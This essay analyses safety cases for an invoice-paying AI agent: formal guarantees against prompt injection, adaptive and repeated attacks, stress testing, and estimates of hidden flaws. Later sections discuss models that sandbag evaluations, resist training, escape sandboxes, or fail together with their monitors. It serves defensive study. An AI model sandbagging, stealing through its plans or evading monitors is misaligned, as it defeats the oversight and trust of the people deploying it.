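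Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. If the agent pays a certain account in 70 per cent of runs with the honest invoice, it must also pay that account in 70 per cent of runs with the planted text.

Garby and colleagues prove a version of this property for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for building agents. Every value in the language carries a label, and so does every conversation with the model. Adding untrusted text to a conversation makes the whole conversation untrusted. Anything the model then writes, including code, is also untrusted, and so is anything that code computes. The label applies whether or not the model obeys instructions in the untrusted text, so nobody has to work out whether it did. An agent can keep its main conversation trusted by reading emails in a separate one.

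The model enters the theorem as a function, *weight*, which gives the probability of each possible response to a conversation. Its values have to behave like probabilities:

weight(conversation, response) ≥ 0

sum of weight(conversation, response) over all responses ≤ 1

These are the only conditions on what the model writes. The function could describe a helpful assistant, a model that steals or a model that types at random. The theorem also assumes nothing about the code a response might turn into.

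The theorem allows any model internals, but it represents the model as a function whose output depends only on the text of the conversation. If the model's provider added a memory shared between conversations, text from the invoice could reach the planning conversation without a label, and the theorem would no longer describe the system. The theorem also treats the tools and data sources as part of the program, and the developer has to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

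The proof compares the real agent with an artificial version that skips any calculation as soon as its label becomes untrusted, and puts an empty value in its place. The artificial version never uses untrusted data, so its trusted results have the same probabilities with either email. It also produces each trusted result at least as often as the real agent, because it skips calculations that might have failed to finish. The two real runs can therefore differ only to the extent that some runs don't finish:

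D ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the shares of runs with each email that do not finish. D is the statistical distance between the two sets of trusted results, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. If 2 per cent of runs with the honest invoice and 4 per cent of runs with the planted text do not finish, D is at most 0.03. If every run finishes, D is zero. A payment that the policy blocks counts as an unfinished run, so an attacker may still be able to stop the agent from paying anyone.

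Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The program that runs their agents and calls the model is also written in Lean, and the theorems are about that program. This avoids a common problem with such proofs, where only a simplified description of the software is proved correct and the real software still contains mistakes.

### Why two attacks succeeded

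Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times on each of three models, 1,296 runs in all. Two attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2 on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

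This does not contradict the theorem. The file is an untrusted source and the payment tool requires a trusted recipient, so under strict labels the agent could not do this task even with the genuine file. To make such tasks possible, the language includes a command, *endorse*, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. In the two failed runs, the agent's plan endorsed the payment details from the file. The guarantee that untrusted data cannot influence trusted outputs applies only to plans without endorsements, although a separate theorem shows that endorsements of this kind cannot leak secrets.

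Probably no labelling scheme could do better here, because the user wanted the agent to do what the file said, and a label that records where the text came from cannot show that somebody has changed it. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind, and its developers had excluded such cases from the threats they set out to stop.

Garby and colleagues say the attack fails without endorsement. This follows from the rules of the language, but they report tests without endorsement only for the other two models, which had resisted every attack anyway. When there was no attack, removing endorsement lowered the share of tasks those models completed from 75 to 62.5 per cent and from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent.

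Endorsement also makes safety depend on the model again, because the privileged model decides what to endorse. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a permissive model from endorsing freely. They suggest allowing endorsement only for values from a fixed list. For example, if the agent sorts emails into eight categories, an attacker who controls the choice gains at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence per endorsement. This would work for categories or yes-or-no answers, but not for the account number on a new supplier's invoice.

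### When the planner itself is dishonest

Noninterference has a more basic limit for a company that distrusts its own model. It restricts the influence of untrusted data, but CaMeL and Randori both treat the privileged model's plan as trusted. Suppose the company's planner is a model trained to steal. When an employee asks it to pay Brook Paper, it writes a plan that pays an account number it memorised in training. No email influenced that number. Nikolaou and colleagues' scheme treats any fixed value written into the plan as trusted, and LLMbda does the same for anything the model writes in a trusted conversation. A policy that checks only where the number came from would allow the payment. The theorem holds for any model, including this one, so it does not rule out the theft.

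Two guarantees for the email agent can therefore both begin with "for every model" and give very different protection:

- For every model, text in an email cannot change which account receives a payment.
- For every model, payments go only to accounts on the supplier list.

A dishonest planner can steal without being prompted by an email. But it can't send money to a stranger if the payment tool accepts only accounts on a list that the agent can't edit. Enforcing the list requires only a simple guard that meets Anderson's requirements, without tracking where data came from.

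Some theorems also cover fewer models than they seem to. Dongol (2026) observes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting is supposed to let outsiders influence it and to reveal private information. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the copy.

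Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense, whatever its plan, if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text. But the proof assumes that each planted instruction produces a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it does not cover a model that looks at a secret before deciding when to obey. A capable misaligned model could do that, and such models are among those that matter most to a safety case. The proof also covers only leaks, not other harmful actions.

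The guarantee in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* also depends on a model if a model translates ordinary language into formal terms, because the guarantee assumes that this translation is faithful. The paper calls faithful translation an active research problem. *PerMIT* (2026) gives machine-checked guarantees for an agent's stored memories and treats the agent as an arbitrary strategy that can adapt its plans to feedback. But it warns that a language model used as a verifier can violate one of the theorem's assumptions, and that the theorem does not establish the verifier's accuracy.

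### Li and Zhao's argument for enforcement outside the model

These systems show that enforcement outside the model can work for some properties. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, go further and argue that nothing else can make an agent's actions safe. Their argument has four steps:

1. Harmful text is harmful because of its content, so a model can learn not to write it.
2. A harmful action is harmful because it exceeds the authority that the user granted, or because it follows an instruction from someone with no authority.
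3. The text that the model reads does not contain this information.
4. Training can therefore teach a model only to react to suspicious wording. A check outside the model, which knows what the user has authorised, has to keep its actions safe.

In the paper's example, a command to delete user 7731 has the same text whether or not the person giving it is allowed to delete accounts. If A is the authority granted and auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, the action is acceptable only if auth(a) is contained in A.

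The first step is true of instructions for making a weapon, but not of everything Li and Zhao count as harmful content. They also count leaked secrets, and whether a text leaks a secret depends on who reads it. For example, emailing a description of an unreleased product to a competitor would damage the company, but emailing it to the company's lawyer would not.

The second step describes theft and unauthorised deletion well, but an agent can also do harm within its authority. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper contains planted praise of itself, and the agent writes an overly favourable review. It had permission to read the paper and to reach any verdict. They propose that irrelevant additions to a document should never change the agent's decision:

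J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d)

Here J is the decision, q the user's request, d the document and δ the irrelevant addition. CaMeL does not enforce this. The email agent would have the same problem if a flattering product description led it to choose the worse of two approved suppliers. Li and Zhao's full definition of a safe action might rule out such cases, because it also requires the action to achieve what the user intended and to be free of an attacker's control. But their proposed external check compares authority and the source of instructions, so it wouldn't detect a bad choice between approved suppliers.

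The third step is the weakest because Li and Zhao's formal argument shows only that a model's output does not contain the granted authority, and the company can put that authority in the input. For example, it can tell the agent that it may pay approved suppliers up to $500, and mark which text came from an email. Li and Zhao cite evidence that models used only the authority they needed in under 15 per cent of requests, but they attribute this to the authority not being in what the models read. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a recent reminder of the permitted targets usually stopped the model, while an older one often did not. This suggests that models can use a stated limit, though unreliably.

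The last step conflicts with Li and Zhao's own leading example. In it, planted text asked an agent to delete a user's account as a demonstration. A model trained to reject prompt injections carried out such requests 78 per cent of the time, while the original model refused. This is good evidence that safety training can make a model less safe. But neither model had an outside record of the user's authority, and the original still judged the request correctly from the text.

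I think a weaker conclusion still holds. Training cannot guarantee that a model stays within its authority, but an external check can compare each action with what the user authorised. This is a strong reason to build such checks, but it doesn't justify removing the model's own defences, which Li and Zhao suggest the checks would allow. Those defences matter most when a check is missing. Someone also has to write down what the model is authorised to do, and Li and Zhao list how to do that for open-ended tasks among their unsolved problems.

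### Where the guarantee stops

Tracking where data came from helps with trade secrets hidden in ordinary prose, a problem that no short rule can solve. If the agent uses a confidential document to write a message, the message inherits the document's label, and a policy can block it from being sent to a supplier regardless of its wording. But the policy would also block a harmless message that the agent wrote after reading the document in the same conversation.

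The proof assumes that the labels are correct. If an attacker used the unchecked tool to change Brook Paper's bank details, the false account number would be labelled trusted because it came from the supplier list, and the payment would go through.

Labels can also get lost between systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent summarised records from a database and passed the summary to a messaging agent, which treated it as a trusted request from its user. Text planted in the database then caused the messaging agent to email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had kept to its own plan. The researchers fixed the problem by giving the agents a separate channel for data and carrying the labels across it.

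CaMeL also relies on its tools being trustworthy. That is reasonable for tools that a company writes itself, but much less so for add-ons from public collections. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 such add-ons that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them.

Other information travels through channels that a proof does not describe. Dongol analyses an agent that may send only the exact reply its user has approved. An attacker who sees the messages learns nothing extra, but one who also measures their timing can sometimes learn whether a private value matches the reply. Anderson's reference monitor likewise relied on the hardware working, the system identifying its users correctly, and other measures protecting the communication lines.

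A policy also prevents only the harms that somebody thought to include. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so a rule about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before a payment, is awkward to express. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. The program assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan, but it should not miss a violation that a loop makes possible. Somebody still has to write the rules, and the email agent has no policy that prevents it from sending Brook Paper a permitted message that is insulting or false, or that commits the company to a bad contract.

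A guard that refuses everything would satisfy all of these safety properties, as Dongol points out for relative security, so a company has to measure usefulness separately. Usefulness still depends on the model, because a better planner can get more done within the same limits.

### Which claims a proof settles

A proof can establish the justification claim for a harm that the policy names, as long as the assumptions hold. The company can then be confident that its agent will not pay an unlisted account next year, even if it knows nothing about the model's internals. It can also replace the model without redoing the proof. The proof does not cover harms that the policy leaves out.

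A proof does not establish that the guard was what kept the system safe. If no money went to an unlisted account last year, the proof shows that the guard would have stopped any attempt to send it there, but it does not show that any attempt occurred.

The assumptions are about the installed system, such as which tools bypass the guard, who can edit the supplier list, and whether the model has a shared memory. A proof about the design cannot show that they are true, and it would not have revealed the configuration error in Anthropic's test environments.

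## What does surviving an adversarial stress test show?

A proof about the email agent's supplier list means little if one of the agent's tools bypasses the guard, so someone has to look for such a tool. In an adversarial stress test, people or programs try to cause the harm that a system is meant to prevent. Testers might send the company forged invoices for a month and try to get a payment sent to their own account.

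An adversarial stress test rules out the explanation that nothing went wrong only because no occasions for harm arose, since the test creates them. Passing it also weakens the explanation that the model meant well, because the attacks come from outside and even a well-meaning model will pay a forged invoice it believes is real.

If testers send a forged invoice and no money leaves the account, either the model ignored the invoice, perhaps because it is good at spotting forgeries, or the permission check refused the payment. Testers can tell which happened by repeating the attacks with the check turned off. They can also send payment requests straight to the check, acting as a misaligned model with their skills would, so that the model plays no part in the result.

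Anthropic has published one comparison with safeguards on and off. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each web environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, without safeguards, and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. By the earlier formula, the safeguards had a sufficiency of (8.0 − 1.4) / 8.0 ≈ 0.83. The reduction can't be attributed entirely to architectural constraints, because the safeguards included a better system prompt (standing instructions to the model) as well as a classifier that detects attacks.

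### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A *fixed attack* comes from a set assembled in advance. An *adaptive attack* is designed by an attacker who knows the defence and usually revises the attack after each failure. Fixed sets take little effort to run and let researchers compare many systems on the same attacks. But developers can build a defence that recognises the known attacks and little else, whereas real attackers choose their attacks after the defence exists.

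In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful material out of a model. The researchers used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most defences failed against over 90 per cent of adaptive attacks.

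| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | 4 | over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A secret that attackers are not supposed to know | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Some defences did far worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96 per cent of the adaptive ones.

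All twelve defences relied on a model's judgement, and none checked the agent's actions against fixed rules. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting an AI monitor as the only barrier, but it provides very little evidence about a spending limit that a bank enforces. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attackers.

The percentages also don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed. The researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In the tests of detectors, the automated attacker could also see the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a fraudster who emails invoices to a company would learn only whether the money arrived.

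### A rule-based check under attack

Developers of rule-based defences such as CaMeL have also tested mostly with fixed attacks, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The paper includes an adaptive test of one such defence, Progent, which compares each tool call with rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Ordinary software makes the comparison, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task. The adaptive attack tried to mislead that model.

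The tasks came from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Garby and colleagues also used. These are the average success rates of the attacks over three runs:

| Tasks | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

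Progent cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, a sufficiency of about 0.84, and the adaptive attack did no better. The email and calendar tasks contribute nothing to this result, because even with no defence the model read the planted instructions and carried on with the user's request. Without the no-defence results in the first column, a reader would probably have credited Progent with a perfect score on those tasks.

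Progent still reduced the share of email and calendar tasks that the agent completed from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent, although there were no successful attacks to prevent. Across all three groups, the share fell from 45 to 27 per cent.

The 2.6 per cent is hard to interpret because nobody ran the adaptive attack without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording they aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. Progent stopped about half of the attacks that would have worked if the success rate without it would have been 5 per cent, and about 95 per cent of them if that rate would have been 50 per cent.

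The test was also small. It used one weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one template for the adaptive attack and eight user tasks in each group. The three runs gave nearly identical averages, but they repeated the same tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on others. Nobody tried to do harm using only actions that the rules allowed. The researchers work for a company that builds tools of this kind, but they conclude only that the result is consistent with rule-based checks being harder to beat than detectors, not that it establishes this. The finding has some support from Progent's developers, who had earlier reported success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent for their adaptive attacks, using a stronger model.

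### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker whose first prompt injection fails can try another. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers using prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Willison (2025) transcribed these figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* from a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*.

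If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rates would be

after 10 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

after 100 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rates are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent. Either some cases must have been much harder to attack than others, or the attacks must have been so alike that they failed for the same reasons. A simple model fits the figures. If 37 per cent of cases resist every attack, and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5 per cent chance of succeeding, the predicted rates are 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent.

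The 37 per cent of cases where the attacker failed are not necessarily immune. If each attempt in those cases had a one in 10,000 chance of success, a hundred attempts would raise the 63 per cent success rate by less than half a percentage point, too little to notice. After 10,000 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in most of them. Long-run risk also can't be estimated by multiplying up a single-attempt rate, which would have overstated the danger here by more than half.

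According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, Gray Swan chose the attacks from a large pool written by expert attackers, selecting ones that had worked on several different models. The attacks were therefore fixed, although Narisetty and colleagues describe the figures as the results of an adaptive test on programming tasks. Anthropic ran such a test separately, and attack success rates for the same model with extended reasoning were much lower, at 0.3 per cent after one attempt and 10.0 per cent after 200. The two tests used different settings, so they aren't a fair comparison of the methods, but they do show that an adaptive attack can be weaker than a good collection of fixed ones.

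### When a failed attack is informative

A test in which every attack fails is evidence of safety only if the attackers would probably have succeeded against a weak system. That depends heavily on their skill, and also on their knowledge of the design. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together broke all of them. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the two runs. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this design succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95 per cent.

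The number of scenarios limits what a stress test can show, even with excellent attackers. When Opus 4.5 used a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, Anthropic's adaptive attacker failed every time, even with 200 attempts. All the 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that it had only 14 scenarios. With zero successes in 14 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

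Anthropic responded to the perfect score by promising stronger attacks. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat reported that attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards on. Either the attacks had improved or the new model was more vulnerable, and in both cases the earlier perfect score was a poor guide to the later results.

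More recently, no attack succeeded against a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That lowers the upper limit on the attack success rate to about 2.3 per cent, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try. Outer layers that scan inputs and block actions were on during the test, so we can't tell from this result alone how much of the protection came from the model.

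Planting flaws measures more directly how well testers find them. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way to do this for ordinary software, in which engineers insert weaknesses and count how many the security testers find. This is another positive control, like running a model organism with the constraint off.

Suppose engineers hide 20 flaws in a copy of the email agent's permission check, and the testers find 15 of them but no real ones. A real flaw that was equally hard to find would have had a 75 per cent chance of turning up. If the company had put the chance of one remaining real flaw at 50 per cent, it should now put it at

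(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%

If the testers had found only 2 of the 20, the same clean result would have lowered the chance only from 50 to 47 per cent, and the company would have learned almost nothing from the test.

It is difficult to make planted flaws as hard to find as real ones. Engineers can plant only the flaws they can think of, and they have probably already searched for those. Planting works better for testing whether a person is paying attention. For example, the company could occasionally slip a forged invoice into the queue of the employee who approves payments over $500, and an approval would show that the employee isn't reading the queue.

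### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Comparing the flaws found by two teams of testers can also help estimate how many both missed. Biologists use this method to count frogs in a pond, and *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposed using it for security flaws.

Suppose two teams attack the same copy of the email agent without talking to each other. Team A finds 12 flaws and Team B finds 10, with 6 flaws on both lists. Team B found half of Team A's flaws. If it finds half of all flaws, its 10 finds imply a total of 20:

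N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. Geer recommends a version that works better for small samples, which adds one to each count and then subtracts one from the answer. It gives a total of (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4 flaws.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. The agent might really have 50 flaws, 10 easy to find and 40 hard. If Team A finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, it finds 8 + 4 = 12. If Team B finds 70 per cent of the easy ones and 7.5 per cent of the hard ones, it finds 7 + 3 = 10. If the teams work independently, the expected overlap is 5.6 easy flaws and 0.3 hard ones, or about 6. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 4 unfound flaws, but the true number is 34.

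Geer describes a partial remedy from earlier work on software design, which is to sort the flaws by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. This works only if every group includes some flaws that more than one team found. In the example, the teams would usually have no hard flaws in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

Research on software inspections suggests that this error is common. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to estimates that are too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Geer suggests at least three independent tests, but four looks safer. Estimates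 can also be too high. If one team specialises in payments and the other in email, they will share few finds even when little remains to be found.

The company may see no sign of the problem in the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlaps between incomplete logs to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from all of them, which would help with harm that nobody saw. In simulations where each record had the same independent chance of being lost, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number about 95 per cent of the time. When Theodoro made losses a fifth more common for actions that one of the three logs could never show, the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, but was barely wider than before.

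An estimate of 4 remaining flaws is therefore best treated as a rough minimum. A low overlap is more useful because it gives a company good reason to keep testing. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, since one of the four flaws might expose the whole mailbox while the other three do no harm.

### Attackers stronger than the testers

The main objection to all such tests is that a company can learn from them only about attackers no stronger than the testers. Nasr and colleagues accept this for their own field, writing that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The objection is more serious when the attacker might be the model inside the system. A misaligned model could be a better hacker than the people who tested its sandbox, and it would have thousands of chances a year. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about.

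Companies can give the testers advantages that real attackers lack, such as the source code and the rules, unlimited attempts, and the ability to issue requests in the model's place. Passing such a test is evidence that the system can withstand attackers who are equally skilled but know less. It doesn't show that the system can withstand more skilled attackers, and AI models keep getting better at finding flaws, so the result will go out of date. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it installed a more capable model or attackers gained access to one, preferably with the strongest available models among the testers.

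Another reply is that an attacker's skill matters much less against some constraints than others. A bank that refuses every payment above a card's limit doesn't read the agent's reasons, so a more persuasive request is still refused. Testers can concentrate on whether money can leave by another route, working through a list of the agent's tools and permissions. If a guard meets Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, they mainly have to check that the installed system matches the design. A clever attacker has far more ways to try to get past a detector that judges the wording of emails, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that attackers use them effectively.

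The company may also be able to accept that an attack will eventually succeed, since the card limit caps what a thief can take. The harm from leaked confidential email has no such limit, so a test that stopped a thousand weaker attackers would offer little reassurance if a stronger one got through.

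## What must still be known about the model inside?

A stress test is reassuring about the model inside a system only if the model is no more skilled than the testers were. Under the justification claim, people therefore still need to know some things about the model, but they can learn them by testing and observing it, without explaining how its internals work.

A safety case built on design usually depends on how capable the model is. If another model acts as the monitor, it also depends on whether the two fail on the same inputs. If the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, the reasoning has to be a good guide to the model's actions.

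### What the model is able to do

The email agent's $2,000 card limit holds against any model that cannot tamper with the bank's systems, which is a fairly safe assumption. Relying on a sandbox means assuming that the model cannot find a way out, which is riskier, since OpenAI's models escaped from theirs through a flaw that a weaker model might never have found. Companies usually support this assumption with test scores. For example, if a model solves only 2 of 40 hacking exercises, the company concludes that it probably can't break out.

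Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. It is the basis of an argument that design brings back the problem of internals:

1. A sandbox is adequate only if the model lacks the ability to escape.
2. The evidence that it lacks the ability is a low test score.
3. A low score is evidence of inability only if the model was trying.
4. Whether it was trying depends on its goals, which are part of its internals.

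A company that built a sandbox to avoid trusting the model would then be trusting it to do its best on the test.

The reply is that the company needs only an upper bound on the model's ability. If it can make the model perform at its best regardless of the model's goals, which researchers call *elicitation*, it doesn't have to know whether the model deliberately underperformed on the first test. Training can draw out this performance even if nobody understands how the weights produce the answers.

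Sandbagging, or performing below one's true ability, has proved difficult to detect. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that testers may not know what that ability is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which scored below their ability unless a hidden trigger was present. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three honest ones, and recommended a sandbagger as the only model fit to deploy. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the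 five correctly.

Detectors can also fail once a model has adapted to them. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to fail maths problems when the prompt mentioned an audit. The AUC of a text-based detector, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.978 to 0.560 after two rounds of retraining the models against it. The retrained models still lost 40 to 49 percentage points of accuracy under audit.

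Another test comes from neuropsychologists, who use it to catch people faking memory loss or other impairments. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-choice questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and has about a 1 per cent chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions, a model that always picks the first option also scores 25 per cent, so the test doesn't catch it.

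Removing sandbagging has gone better than detecting it. In the auditing game, training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so it was an unreliable way to identify sandbaggers. This is hardly a defect for a safety case, because if training raises an honest model's score from 30 to 50 per cent, the sandbox still has to contain a model that can score 50 per cent.

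But the training has to match the test closely. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations of other tasks did not remove sandbagging. Soopal and colleagues trained one of their models on 50 correct maths solutions, and its accuracy under audit fell from 4 to 1 per cent. Those examples didn't include any mention of an audit, so the training may not have covered the condition in which the model held back.

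Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it cannot reward good solutions that a model never tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built model organisms that resisted training in this way. One passed about 65 per cent of coding tests normally, but about 20 per cent when there were signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely raised the lower figure, while training on correct examples from a much smaller model restored full performance in about 100 steps.

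That last result supports testing from outside, since it suggests that a weaker model can sometimes supply the demonstrations. Jang and colleagues call it encouraging but expected, because they had produced the flaw by narrow training that is easy to undo. They found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back when they have enough information about their training, but they did not find that those models can resist that training.

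People can therefore set a reasonable ceiling on abilities that somebody can already demonstrate, but the ceiling is much less certain for other abilities. Before OpenAI's models found the flaw in their sandbox, nobody could have trained them on an example of exploiting it. Engineers could have trained them on known flaws, but that would have been a different task. A company can add a margin by assuming that its model is as good as the best hacker anyone knows of, but this doesn't help if the model is even better.

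### When the model and its monitor fail together

Suppose a second model reviews every payment that the email agent requests. On a given invoice, the agent fails if it requests a bad payment, and the monitor fails if it would approve one. If p₁ and p₂ are their failure rates, the chance that both fail on the same invoice is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. The second term is their covariance. If each model fails on 1 per cent of invoices, then

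with ρ = 0: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

with ρ = 0.1: 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, or about 11 in 10,000

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the agent's failures and the monitor's makes joint failure about eleven times as common. When the agent fails, the monitor also fails in 10.9 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

Correlation matters even more when failures are rare. If both rates fall to 0.1 per cent and ρ stays at 0.1, the joint rate is about 101 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for independent failures. Making both models ten times as reliable reduces joint failures by a factor of about eleven, rather than the factor of a hundred expected if failures were independent.

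Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

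Each program was very reliable, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more of them failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. In one shared mistake, programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Nobody had copied anyone else, but some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone in the same way.

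Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating their work. They had tested one small program and concluded that extra versions might help less than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

A repeat of the experiment with AI programmers supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 versions of the program from AI agents, using several developers' models and three programming languages. Two or more versions failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions contained the same mistake about circles.

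Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad version, which produced over half of all the failures. The other versions failed about 173 times on average. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

Language models also make many of the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. This shows that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Models that graded others' answers also overrated weaker models, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The 60 per cent figure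 can't serve as ρ in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for Bloomfield and Rushby, who want AI-based guards to be both different from the systems they watch and demonstrably more reliable.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 open models the same true and false claims and found an average correlation, ρ, of 0.25 between the models' errors. In the payment example, that would mean about 26 joint failures in 10,000. The actual number could be higher, because they expect errors to correlate more when one model judges another's output than when both judge a fixed claim.

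Choosing a monitor from a different model family helped only a little. When probes read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, because these models erred so often that many errors would have coincided by chance. The same drop in correlation would help more if each model failed on only 1 per cent of inputs, cutting joint failures from about 37 to 27 in 10,000.

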